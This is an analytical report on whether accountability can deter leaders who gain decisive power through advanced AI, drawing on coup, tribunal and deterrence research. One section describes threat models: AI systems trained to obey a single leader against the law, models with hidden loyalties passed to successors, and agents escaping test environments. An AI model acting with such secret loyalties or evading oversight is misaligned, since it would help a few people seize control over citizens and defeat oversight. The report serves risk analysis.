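# Can accountability deter people who gain decisive power through advanced AI?

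## What does it mean to hold decisive power through AI, and to be accountable for it?

Accountability means having to answer for one's acts to someone who can impose a penalty. Most people who hold power over others are accountable in some way. Voters can remove a prime minister, a court martial can try a general, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. International courts can now try a head of state for mass atrocity, which is large-scale, deliberate violence against civilians. One purpose of penalties is to deter powerful people from abusing their power.

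In recent years, a small group of researchers has argued that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could let one person or a handful of people take control of a state with little help, and then keep it. Most of the people best placed to try already answer to someone, as presidents, generals and the heads of AI companies do. Whether the prospect of punishment could restrain them depends on what accountability consists of and how much power they would hold by the time anyone tried to hold them to account.

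### Accountability and its forms

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), treats accountability as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. Scholars have disputed whether the definition should include a possible penalty. Bovens includes it because without one the actor is only supplying information. The penalty can be informal. Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner, went before two courts after allegations of nepotism and corruption, and Bovens also counts the collapse of her public image and career as a consequence.

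Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, add the condition that people must generally accept that the standards are legitimate and that the forum has the right to apply them. On this view, a state that attacks its rival may constrain it without holding it to account. They also distinguish accountability from checks and balances. An American president's veto is a check because it stops a law before it takes effect, whereas impeachment holds a president to account after the misconduct. Accountability always works after the fact, though the expectation of a penalty can change conduct beforehand.

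They list seven forms of accountability that operate in world politics, from a superior's power over a subordinate to the diffuse judgment of the public. The table below condenses the list and adds elections, which they leave out because global institutions do not hold them.

| Form | Who imposes the penalty | What the power-holder can lose | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Judges, with police to carry out their orders | Liberty, property, authority to act | Someone able and willing to make an arrest |
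| Elections | Voters | Office | A count that the loser cannot overrule |
| Dismissal | A superior, a parliament or a board | Post and career | Staff who stop obeying the person dismissed |
| Sanctions | Other states, funders, investors | Trade, aid, access to capital | A target who needs what others withhold |
| Loss of reputation | Peers and the public | Prestige and cooperation | Reliable information, and a target who needs goodwill |

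Every row depends on someone still being strong enough to punish. "Those who would hold power-wielders to account need power themselves," as Grant and Keohane put it, and their examples long predate advanced AI. Iraq under Saddam Hussein expelled United Nations weapons inspectors in 1998, even though the great powers backed the inspections. Financially self-sufficient autocracies, such as North Korea, are very hard to hold to account. The United States was largely immune from sanctions over its attack on Iraq in 2003 because it had ample force and its public did not mind foreign criticism. Penalties have worked better in trade disputes between states of roughly equal strength.

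### Punishment and denial

The political scientist Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), defines deterrence as dissuading people from an act by making them believe they will lose more than they can expect to gain. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty after the act. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, so there seems little point in trying. Defense Priorities, an American foreign-policy think tank, describes the military version of denial as showing that one can and will mount a successful defence.

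The threat of a life sentence is punishment, and an army that will refuse illegal orders is denial. The strategist Glenn Snyder drew this distinction in 1959, but he cautioned that it cannot be made absolutely sharp, as Yamashita notes in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. A prosecutor who arrests plotters halfway through a coup, for example, does some of both. Denial can stop even a person who does not care about prison, whereas punishment has to wait until the act is over and fails if the act has given the offender control of the courts.

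Nye also contrasts nuclear deterrence, where the United States has aimed at total prevention, with crime, which it deters only imperfectly. A city can tolerate some burglary, but seizing lasting control over a state is closer to the nuclear case, because even if a society deters nearly every plotter, the one it fails to deter takes control of its courts.

### Degrees of decisive power

Decisive power is power so great that no court, rival or population can remove or punish its holder. People approach it gradually, and as they do, fewer others can punish them.

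A head start in AI is the mildest case. The head of a company whose internal systems are months ahead of its competitors' has a commercial and perhaps a strategic advantage, but prosecutors, regulators and a board can all still act. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), warn that a lead of months could become an enormous gap once AI systems themselves speed up AI research. (Forethought is a research organisation.)

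Controlling one institution, such as a company, a ministry or an army, brings someone closer to decisive power, because they command many of the people who might otherwise report or resist them. But it still falls well short. Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that no single institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions.

Whoever controls a state can usually control its police, prisons and judges, but still faces foreign courts, sanctions, the armies of other countries, and the risk of a revolt or another coup. Very small groups have seized control of states. According to Hadshar, 60 soldiers deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such plotters succeed when larger forces choose not to intervene. They did not hold decisive power, because those larger forces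 could have removed them later.

Dominance over other states would also remove the outside constraints. Forethought argues that very rapid AI development might put one country so far ahead that whoever seized power there could go on to control the rest of the world. In April 2025 it named the United States as the country at the frontier and China as a possible successor. That ruler would then have complete impunity, meaning escape from any legal penalty for a serious crime. This impunity might also be permanent. Hadshar suggests that a government run by AI systems could go on pursuing a dictator's aims after the dictator's death.

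### Who might attempt it, and how AI would help

An AI-enabled power grab is the use of advanced AI by one person or a small group to take control of a state or another institution unlawfully. Forethought thinks heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are most likely to attempt one. A head of state often already has formal command of the armed forces, whereas the head of an AI company may have the best AI but no army, and the government may be watching them.

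That difference shows up in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, where the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The figure assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and reliably does what its operators intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The total for routes that involve only a company leader is lower, about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government. These numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model, and their ordering is probably more reliable than the percentages.

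Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that "almost unimaginable power" is coming and that it is deeply unclear whether existing political systems are mature enough to wield it.

One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader, meaning systems that developers train to carry out that person's orders even when the orders break the law. Dictators have always relied on soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom may refuse. A leader who replaced them with obedient machines would no longer need their cooperation. Forethought expects resistance to such designs, above all in armies, but gives reasons why they could come about anyway. Leaders have lawful authority, so a demand that machines obey them can sound reasonable. It is also hard to specify in advance what a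 machine should do when courts and presidents disagree about what is legal. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government hurries to deploy robot soldiers during a crisis. They are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict.

An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution while working for someone else. Forethought considers an executive at a leading AI project the most likely beneficiary. Once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, each generation could pass a hidden loyalty to the next, and governments and armies could end up buying products that carry it. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though Hadshar calls these very basic and easy to detect. Detection methods will also improve, but outside auditors may not get enough access, or may not have AI strong enough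 to examine the leading project's systems.

The remaining factor is exclusive access, which means that a few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else's in fields such as weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading projects, and so could a government decision to merge them. Within a project, security rules might keep employees from using the strongest systems while executives and senior officials retained access.

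These factors would weaken accountability at different points. A secret loyalty would deny Bovens's forum the information it needs. The forum may also be unable to judge what the actor tells it if only the actor has AI good enough to check. Even then, a penalty needs people to carry it out. Forethought proposes safeguards, including audits and rules requiring AI systems to obey the law. Anthropic already tells its model Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power, even when Anthropic asks. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, singles out that passage as especially striking.

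Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that force is much harder to seize than many people in AI safety suppose. That argument concerns rogue AI overthrowing governments, and it carries less weight against a president, who already has lawful command of troops. A related reason for doubt is that armies may be slow to buy new technology. Hadshar agreed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that they can be, but found this worrying because an army with little practice in vetting AI might adopt it slowly for years and then deploy it in a rush.

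### Slower routes, with no coup

A coup is a crime with a specific date and culprit, but Hadshar's account of extreme power concentration includes economic and informational processes that may have neither.

The economic process starts with automation. If AI does most of the work, income moves from wages to the owners of capital, and governments may come to depend on revenue from AI companies instead of taxes on their citizens' work. They would then benefit less from keeping citizens healthy, educated and content. Hadshar compared this with oil when talking to 80,000 Hours, giving rough figures of 30% of government revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway has no trouble with democracy. Its institutions may have been strong enough before the money arrived, or 30% may be too little to free a government from depending on its citizens. If the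 second explanation is right, established democracies have less protection than they might hope, since AI could end up supplying nearly all of a government's revenue.

A more extreme possibility is that one country or company outgrows the rest of the world combined. Hadshar treats this as speculative. The country or company would have to begin with more than half of world output, give up some of the gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading.

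The informational process, which Hadshar calls epistemic interference, erodes people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. Some of it would be deliberate, such as secrecy or lobbying tailored to each legislator. It could also happen without anyone planning it, if events move too fast for people to follow or if people come to rely on AI advisers whose training has biased them towards their makers' interests.

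Writing for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines that this could lead to a United States that still holds elections, but where small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by technology companies. Nobody has a job, and the candidate who promises the best handouts wins. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. A prosecutor might find a bribe or a fraud somewhere in this scenario, but the punishment would be for that crime and not for the concentration of power, which might itself break no law.

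People and companies can be held accountable even for lawful conduct. In the late 1990s, activists attacked Nike over its contractors' sweatshops, although the company had not necessarily done anything illegal. Grant and Keohane use the case to show how reputation and consumer pressure can enforce a standard that isn't in any statute. Such pressure requires a public that knows the facts and has something to withhold, and the economic and informational processes weaken both conditions.

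Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a case with no culprit. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they needed human participation. As machines replace that participation, institutions could drift away from human interests without any coordinated bid for power, because those who refuse to automate lose out to those who automate. Some people end up in charge in Hadshar's version, but perhaps nobody does in this one, in which case a threat of punishment would have nobody to deter.

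### AI at the end of 2026

In April 2025 Forethought wrote that its risk factors all depended on AI much more advanced than anything then available. AI has since advanced part of the way to that level. By December 2026 AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own, often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. A UK government study found AI models more persuasive in ordinary chats than expert human canvassers. Steckler is sceptical about takeover but regards agents that escape their test environments and hack companies as a serious concern. But states still rely on human soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and on 26 November 2026 nonplus wrote about the capture of lasting control through AI as a future event.

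## How often have leaders responsible for mass harm escaped punishment?

Most of those responsible for the deadliest violence in history never stood trial. The number who did depends on which leaders one counts and over what period, but nearly all of them had lost power first. All the evidence about punishment so far comes from rulers who depended on human soldiers and officials.

### The deadliest events in history

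In *The Great Big Book of Horrible Things* (2011), Matthew White tried to find out what happened to the leaders most responsible for the 100 deadliest human-caused events. According to Live Science's *Kim Jong-Il's Natural Death Typical for Dictators*, 49% ruled until they died of natural causes, 11% retired in peace and 8% died naturally in exile. Another 9% were tried and executed, 8% were assassinated, 7% died in battle, 4% went to prison and 4% killed themselves.

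So at most 13% were formally punished, meaning they were either imprisoned or tried and executed. The true share may be lower, since a new ruler can imprison a predecessor without a trial. White counts about 60% as having "lived happily ever after", which includes those who died in power or retired but not those who went into exile.

Another 15% died in battle or were assassinated. Bovens would not call this accountability, because no forum heard the leader's explanation or passed judgement on it. The danger of dying in battle gives a ruler a reason to avoid war, or to win it, but little reason to spare civilians, because an opposing army will try to kill a commander whether or not they have harmed any. Fear of assassination may even make a ruler more violent towards suspected rivals.

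The tally has other weaknesses. Many people share responsibility for a war or famine, so identifying those most responsible requires judgment. With only 100 events, judging five or six differently could noticeably change the 13% figure. The list also suffers from a selection effect, because a ruler usually needs years of secure power to kill on this scale, and those whom rivals stopped early killed too few people to be included. Their absence probably makes impunity look more common than it is among everyone who sets out to commit atrocities.

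Many of White's leaders also lived before any international court existed. The first international war crimes trials opened at Nuremberg in 1945, according to *Leaders Facing Justice*, a Council on Foreign Relations timeline by Klobucista, Lee and colleagues. White's list goes back to antiquity and includes Genghis Khan, whom only a rebel or a rival army could have punished. These older cases are a poor guide to a president's risk of punishment today, but they may be the better comparison for a ruler with decisive power, because no court would be able to act against that ruler either.

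### What happens after leaders leave office

The Archigos dataset, which Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza present in *Introducing Archigos*, has clearer rules. It lists as leaders the people who actually exercised power in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, so Rafael Trujillo counts as leader of the Dominican Republic even between 1938 and 1942, when someone else was president. For each leader, it records the most severe outcome within a year of losing power: no punishment, exile, imprisonment or death. House arrest counts as imprisonment, and refuge in a foreign embassy counts as exile.

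About 75% of the 2,573 leaders whose fate could be classified went unpunished in that year. Whether a leader was punished depended heavily on how they had left office.

| How the leader lost power | Leaders | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the rules (election defeat, term limit, retirement) | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregularly (mostly coups, revolts and assassinations) | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
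| Through removal by another state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

The table omits 41 leaders whom Archigos groups under natural death or illness. Of the 154 leaders who went to prison, 118 had lost power irregularly or been deposed by another state.

Goemans and colleagues also found that leaders who came to power irregularly were over three times as likely to lose it irregularly. Someone who takes power in a coup therefore runs a much higher risk of exile, prison or death than an elected president. But the people who impose these penalties are often those who overthrew the leader, and they may care more about removing a rival than punishing a crime.

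In Haiti, an extreme example, 64% of leaders suffered some punishment after leaving office. Between 1908 and 1915, one president after another went into exile, to prison or to his death, and a mob tore the last one to pieces. People kept competing for the job anyway. Goemans and colleagues suggest they did so because the presidency offered great wealth and because staying out of power could be just as dangerous, since whoever ruled might persecute a rival.

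Archigos cannot show how often leaders escape punishment for mass atrocities. Most of the leaders it covers never committed one, so the 93% who left by the rules and went unpunished had mostly done little to be punished for. It also records no later fate for leaders who died naturally in office, the largest group in White's tally. Finally, it follows leaders for only a year after they leave office, which is too short for most trials. Hissène Habré of Chad, for example, lost power in 1990 and went on trial in 2015.

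Goemans and colleagues looked at 56 transitions to democracy since 1974. The outgoing rulers were autocrats, who are more likely than leaders in general to have abused people. Only 16 of these rulers went into exile or to prison within a year.

### How the worst atrocities since 1945 ended

A ruler who still commands an army when the killing stops is hard to arrest. *How very massive atrocities end* (Conley and Hazlett, 2021) helps show how often rulers are in that position. It examines every mass atrocity since 1945 in which a government or an armed group killed at least 50,000 civilians, 43 in total.

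In 16 of these cases, the killing ended as planned because the perpetrators had achieved their aims, often by eliminating whatever threat they believed their victims posed. In another 16, the perpetrators kept their power but switched to a strategy that no longer relied on mass killing. In the remaining 11, they were defeated. *New Dataset and Typology*, a summary from the World Peace Foundation, where Conley works, adds that atrocities that ended as planned lasted 3.9 years on average, compared with 7.3 for the others.

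In 32 of 43 cases, or 74%, the killing stopped without anyone defeating those who had organised it. Conley and Hazlett classified how atrocities ended, not whether leaders were tried, so this figure is not an impunity rate. A leader who survives the end of an atrocity may still lose power and face a court later. But the figure suggests that most perpetrators were strong enough to resist arrest at the time. Armed foreign intervention was the main cause of the ending in only four cases, three of which involved regime change. No neutral peacekeeping mission ended an atrocity of this size.

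The trend is somewhat encouraging. Fewer atrocities have ended as the perpetrators planned in recent decades, and more have ended with a change of strategy. Conley and Hazlett think outsiders could encourage such changes by making killing more politically damaging or more expensive.

Even defeat may not lead to a trial. Vietnam's army drove Pol Pot from power in Cambodia, but he lived for almost two more decades and died in 1998 while a faction of his own party held him under house arrest. Cambodia and the United Nations did not set up a tribunal for leaders of his movement until 2003.

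### Leaders of violent groups since 2002

The International Criminal Court (ICC), a permanent court in The Hague, began work in 2002. It can try individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, mainly when the crimes took place in a member state or when the United Nations Security Council refers a case. In an undergraduate thesis at Emory University, *Influences on the International Criminal Court's Investigation and Prosecution Decisions*, Verizova (2024) followed 568 potential persons of interest to the court. Each had led, served in or had links with a government or armed group that killed at least 25 civilians in at least one year between 2002 and 2022.

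The ICC acted against 43 of them (about 8%), and other courts acted against 129 (about 23%). No one the ICC investigated also faced another court, so together the figures suggest that about 70% faced no legal action of any kind.

That is more than double the 13% in White's tally, but White counted penalties among people responsible for enormous death tolls. Verizova counted legal action, which may be only an investigation, and included people whose groups had killed a few dozen civilians.

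The ICC investigated 5% of top leaders, compared with 7% of those just below them and 15% of lower-ranking members and associates. Verizova suggests that evidence against top leaders may be harder to get, or that the court may defer to them. Part of the gap could also come from how Verizova found the names. Many came from news articles and the reports of human rights organisations, which are unlikely to mention a minor commander unless someone has already accused them of something, so the 15% may be too high.

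Government officials, however, were about as likely as rebels to face investigation. Everyone the ICC investigated had already been named in reports by human rights organisations, though the court investigated only 13% of those named. If such publicity is necessary for an investigation, a leader who can keep abuses secret has a good chance of avoiding the court altogether.

### Are more leaders going on trial?

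Courts have tried many more former heads of state and government since the 1980s than before. Most published counts are based on *Prosecuting Heads of State*, a 2009 book edited by Ellen Lutz and Caitlin Reiger. Open Society Foundations' *The Era of Accountability* (2009) counts at least 69 since 1990. At an event about the book, the host from the International Peace Institute (2009) gave the figure as 67 and said that most of these leaders had received free and fair trials. The International Center for Transitional Justice later put the total for all of modern history at only about 70, mostly since the early 1980s.

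These numbers differ slightly, but they imply three or four prosecutions a year after 1990 and very few before 1980. They also include leaders accused only of financial crimes, such as stealing public money, and count them the same as leaders accused of ordering massacres.

It is harder to say whether the rate has risen. There are more independent states than in 1950, and more of them hold elections, so there are more former leaders to prosecute. Calculating a rate for mass atrocities would require the number of living leaders responsible for such atrocities, which none of these counts includes.

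Still, prosecutions started from close to zero. After the trials of German and Japanese leaders in the 1940s, no international tribunal for such crimes existed until the Security Council created one for the former Yugoslavia in 1993. The tribunal for Rwanda, created a year later, sentenced the former prime minister Jean Kambanda to life imprisonment after he pleaded guilty to genocide. Courts in several countries have tried former presidents since the book came out, most recently in South Korea and Brazil. A leader responsible for mass atrocity is probably more likely to face trial than before, though Verizova's figures suggest that most still do not.

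### Who ends up in court

The table below covers five of the best-known defendants, followed by two whom the United States seized while they were in power.

| Leader | How he lost power | Who delivered him to the court | Outcome by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slobodan Milošević, Yugoslavia | Election defeat and mass protests, 2000 | The new Serbian government | Died in 2006 before a verdict |
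| Charles Taylor, Liberia | Resignation as rebels closed in, 2003 | Nigeria, at the request of Liberia's new president | 50 years in prison |
| Saddam Hussein, Iraq | US-led invasion, 2003 | American forces | Execution in 2006 |
| Jorge Videla, Argentina | Retirement in 1981; military rule ended in 1983 | An elected government at home | Life sentence, pardon, then 50 years |
| Rodrigo Duterte, Philippines | End of his term, 2022 | His successor's government | On trial since 30 November 2026 |
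| Manuel Noriega, Panama | US invasion, 1989 | American forces | Long prison sentence |
| Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela | US raid, January 2026 | American forces | Trial due in June 2027 |

International prosecutors charged Milošević in 1999 and Taylor in 2003, when both were still presidents, but neither was arrested at the time. Milošević went to The Hague in 2001, after a new government that wanted Western aid took power in Serbia. Klobucista and colleagues describe him as the first former head of state to stand trial for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide.

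Former Liberian president Charles Taylor accepted asylum in Nigeria and might have stayed there if Liberia's next elected president had not asked Nigeria to hand him over in 2006. The Special Court for Sierra Leone later convicted him over atrocities by rebels in Sierra Leone, which borders Liberia. He was the first former head of state convicted by an international tribunal since the aftermath of the Second World War.

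American troops captured Saddam Hussein eight months after taking Baghdad. A US-appointed Iraqi council created the tribunal that convicted him over the execution of about 150 Shia Iraqis from the town of Dujail. Whether this was accountability in Grant and Keohane's sense depends on how widely Iraqis accepted the tribunal's right to judge him.

Videla led the military government that took power in Argentina in 1976, during a campaign of kidnapping and killing known as the Dirty War. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Dictator Demise Study* (2019) classes his departure in 1981 as voluntary retirement. He was safe while fellow officers ruled, but they gave up power in 1983 after losing a war with Britain over the Falkland Islands. In 1985 a civilian court sentenced him to life imprisonment. A president later pardoned him, but the Supreme Court eventually overturned the pardon, and he returned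 to court over the theft of babies from political opponents. He died in prison in 2013. The Archigos dataset follows leaders for only a year after they leave office, so it would not record his trials, imprisonment or death in prison.

Duterte also left office lawfully, when his single term as president ended. His daughter became vice-president under his successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., and he remained free for almost three years. In March 2025, after the alliance between the two families broke down, Philippine police arrested Duterte and the government sent him to the ICC. The Philippines had left the court in 2019, but its judges can still try crimes committed before the country left.

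The ICC opened the trial of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte on 30 November 2026. Duterte, 81, pleaded not guilty to three counts of crimes against humanity over killings in his campaign against drugs, according to AsiaOne's *Ex-Philippine leader Duterte led 'slaughter of civilians', prosecutors say at ICC trial* (2026). The charges list 84 murders and two attempted murders between 2011 and 2019, which prosecutors call a sample, ABC News' *Ex-Philippine President Duterte's trial opens at International Criminal Court* (2026) reports. Estimates of the campaign's death toll during his presidency range from about 6,000, reported by police, to 30,000, claimed by some human rights groups.

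Duterte's lawyers argue that the killings do not amount to crimes against humanity. They also say he is too frail to participate fully in his defence, but an independent panel found him fit to stand trial. Prosecutors plan to call 70 to 100 witnesses, so the case will probably last for months. If convicted, he could receive a life sentence. The Trump administration has imposed sanctions on the court and its staff.

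The International Criminal Court (ICC) has never secured a lasting conviction of anyone who led a country. *Duterte at the ICC* (Anderson, 2026) calls the trial of Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, the court's highest-level trial. But the ICC had already tried Laurent Gbagbo, a former president of Ivory Coast, and acquitted him in 2019.

All five men had lost power before a court had them in custody. In every case except Saddam Hussein's, a successor government either held the trial or helped hand over the defendant. Such a government controls the police who can arrest the old leader, and it may want to do so to gain foreign aid or weaken his supporters. A ruler who never leaves power, or who can choose a loyal successor and keep that successor loyal, largely avoids this danger.

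The pattern in these cases fits the Archigos figures, although five famous cases cannot prove that losing power is what makes a trial possible. In Kenya, by contrast, the accused gained power while their cases were open. The ICC had charged Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto over violence that killed about 1,300 people after the 2007 election, and in 2013 they won the presidency and vice-presidency. By 2016 the court had dropped both cases, citing witness tampering and a lack of cooperation. The evidence might have been weak anyway, but the two men's winning office did not make the prosecutors' work easier.

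Losing power is often not enough to bring a leader to justice, however. Zine al-Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia fled to Saudi Arabia in 2011. Tunisian courts convicted him in his absence, but the Saudis refused to extradite him and he died in exile without going to prison. Sudan's army overthrew Omar al-Bashir in 2019, ten years after the ICC charged him, but said it would not hand him over. A Sudanese court instead sentenced him to two years for corruption and financial crimes. Habré lived in Senegal for more than two decades after a coup removed him, and Senegal tried him only after the International Court of Justice ruled that it must try or extradite him. The case involved some 40,000 political killings, and he died in prison in 2021.

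Some leaders have also escaped lasting punishment after being prosecuted. A Guatemalan court convicted former president Efraín Ríos Montt of genocide in May 2013, when he was 86. The constitutional court annulled the ruling within days, and he died during a second trial. Hosni Mubarak of Egypt received a life sentence in 2012 for complicity in the deaths of protesters but went free in 2017. Augusto Pinochet of Chile died in 2006, after years of legal proceedings, without a conviction.

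### Sitting leaders seized by a stronger state

A foreign invasion can sometimes remove the protection a leader gets from holding office. Noriega was Panama's military ruler when American troops invaded in December 1989. He surrendered on 3 January 1990 and was tried in Florida, where a jury convicted him of drug trafficking and other crimes. American courts rejected his claim to immunity as a head of state, partly because the United States had never recognised him as one.

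Maduro's case is similar. American forces seized him and his wife, Cilia Flores, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. *June 1 trial date set for Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro* (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026) reports that the Trump administration calls the raid a law enforcement operation, while Maduro calls it a kidnapping and himself a prisoner of war. American prosecutors had first charged him in 2020, but he remained in power for nearly six more years, until the United States was willing to use force.

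These two men are only narrow exceptions to the rule that leaders are tried after they lose power, because the operation that captured each man also removed him from power. Each operation required a state far stronger than the leader's own. Nobody has attempted such an operation against the ruler of a nuclear-armed country, and it would be impossible by definition against a ruler with decisive power. Both prosecutions also began over drug offences rather than violence against the leaders' own citizens, so they are limited evidence that stronger states will use force to punish atrocities.

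In October 2026, prosecutors added allegations of human rights abuses during Maduro's presidency, according to PBS News' *New U.S. indictment charges former Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro with torture* (2026). Fisher (2026), in *Nicolás Maduro indictment*, reports that Maduro and Flores pleaded not guilty to the new charges, which concern the torture of American citizens.

Maduro argues that the whole case is unlawful. Ammon News' *Venezuela’s Maduro asserts immunity, urges US judge to dismiss charges* (2026) notes that international law has long protected sitting heads of state from prosecution abroad. Prosecutors reply that the United States has not recognised Maduro as president since January 2019 and that courts must accept the executive's decision. Dodge (2026), in *U.S. Government Responds to Maduro’s Immunity Arguments*, thinks Maduro will have difficulty winning his motion to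 dismiss.

Alvin Hellerstein, the judge who had overseen the case, died in October. *Maduro Gets New Judge, Analisa Torres* (Lopez, 2026) reports that Judge Analisa Torres has replaced him. *New York Prosecutors Strengthen Case Against Nicolás Maduro and Cilia Flores' Immunity* (Torres, 2026) reports that a hearing on immunity is due on 17 December 2026. If the judge rejects the immunity claim, the trial will begin on 14 June 2027.

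## When can the threat of punishment change a leader's choice?

Nearly every leader who has gone on trial had already lost power. Anyone thinking of seizing power may conclude from this that they will be punished only if they lose. Whether the threat of punishment could still deter them depends on how likely they think they are to win, what they expect to happen if they lose, and what they fear will happen if they do nothing. Economists and criminologists have studied similar choices among ordinary offenders.

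### Certainty and severity

The standard economic account comes from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968). In Becker's model, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. A penalty deters them more when it is larger or more likely.

*Do International Criminal Tribunals Deter or Exacerbate Humanitarian Atrocities?* (Ku and Nzelibe, 2006) quotes an example from the economist Gordon Tullock. One system gives burglars a one-in-100 chance of a year in prison, and another gives them a one-in-1,000 chance of ten years. The expected sentence in both is just under four days, and Tullock doubted that burglars would behave very differently.

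Becker showed that a person's attitude to risk determines whether a higher chance of punishment deters them more than a harsher penalty. If they are neutral about risk, raising the chance of punishment by 10% deters them exactly as much as raising the penalty by 10%. Raising the chance deters them more if they like risk, and less if they dislike it. Police and courts cost money, so governments may be tempted to catch few people and punish them harshly. Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries did so in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

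In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews research on real offenders and concludes that the likelihood of arrest deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. In one randomised trial, the imminent threat of a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. The threat of longer sentences had much less effect. Californians who risked 25 years or more for their next serious offence had arrest rates about 20% below those of a comparable group. Tougher federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. In Florida, offending barely fell at the age of 18, when adult courts take over and penalties rise sharply. Nagin infers that adding years to an already long sentence deters few people, if any.

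Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, object to studying the certainty of punishment on its own, because every punishment also has some severity and arrives with some speed. The three interact, so a harsher penalty may achieve little if hardly anyone expects to suffer it. Mears and Stafford also think it is still unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters crime at all.

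### How far this applies to rulers

Studies of teenagers and people with unpaid fines are a weak guide to how generals behave. People who plot to take over a state usually have time to plan and a career to lose, so they may weigh the risks more carefully than a car thief does. But plotters who succeed, unlike car thieves, often gain control of the police, and this is the main reason to be careful about applying criminological research to rulers.

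Ku and Nzelibe's data on coups in Africa from 1955 to 2003 show that participants fared far worse when the coup failed. After failed coups, about 80% of the participants they traced died, were imprisoned, exiled or arrested, or lost their posts. The share who died was 35%. After successful coups, 1% suffered any of these penalties. For comparison, Ku and Nzelibe estimate that a violent offender in the United States has about a 43% chance of being arrested and convicted.

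The real gap is probably smaller than 80% versus 1%, but still very large. The 80% is probably too high, because when participants in the same coup met different fates, Ku and Nzelibe recorded the worst one. The 1% is too low as a measure of lifetime risk, because it covers only what happened around the time of the coup. Several successful plotters, including Samuel Doe of Liberia and Thomas Sankara of Burkina Faso, died violently after some years in power.

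These penalties did not deter everyone. Ku and Nzelibe count 89 successful coups, 112 failed ones and 147 plots that governments announced they had uncovered. They argue that plotters must give little weight to the risk of death, since the most coup-prone countries also tended to punish plotters most harshly. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, for instance, everyone they traced after a failed coup was dead, though their list includes only one failed coup there. But this pattern could arise because rulers who face many plots punish plotters more harshly in response. The data leave out anyone the penalties deterred, so they cannot show how many people that was.

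We can also learn little from them about presidents who already hold office. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the chief executive, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The dataset excludes 52 self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes powers that the constitution does not allow. A president who tries this already commands the police and the army, and may therefore have better odds of success than a colonel and less to fear from failure.

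### When an attempt to seize power pays

Becker's reasoning can be adapted to a plotter with a few symbols:

- p is the chance that the attempt succeeds.
- V is the value the plotter places on power.
- C is the cost of punishment to the plotter.
- q is the chance of punishment after failure.
- r is the chance of punishment after success.

If doing nothing is worth zero, an attempt pays when:

p(V − rC) > (1 − p)qC

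The left side is the expected gain from success, allowing for the possibility of later punishment. The right side is the expected loss from failure. Rearranging gives the chance of success above which the attempt becomes worthwhile:

p > qC / (V + (q − r)C)

Suppose V is 100 and C is 300, so the punishment is three times as bad as power is good. Let q be 0.8, close to the African figure, and let r be zero. The plotter's expected gain is then positive if the attempt's chance of success exceeds 240/340, or about 0.71. The table shows how changing one number at a time affects this threshold and the expected gain.

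| Case | Attempt pays if p exceeds | Expected gain at p = 0.8 | Expected gain at p = 0.95 | Expected gain at p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.71 | 32 | 83 | 100 |
| Twice the penalty (C = 600) | 0.83 | −16 | 71 | 100 |
| Certain punishment after failure (q = 1) | 0.75 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Some risk after success (r = 0.1) | 0.77 | 8 | 55 | 70 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Doubling the penalty deters a plotter with an 80% chance of success but makes little difference to one with a 95% chance. Even a penalty ten times as severe would raise the threshold only to 96%. When success is certain and winners go unpunished, no penalty deters, because the plotter will never suffer it.

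This is an extreme case of Mears and Stafford's point about certainty and severity. A severe penalty needs certainty to work, and that certainty disappears as the plotter becomes more likely to succeed. In the starting case, a plotter with an 80% chance of success has a 16% chance of punishment. At a 95% chance of success, the chance of punishment is 4%, and at 100% it is zero.

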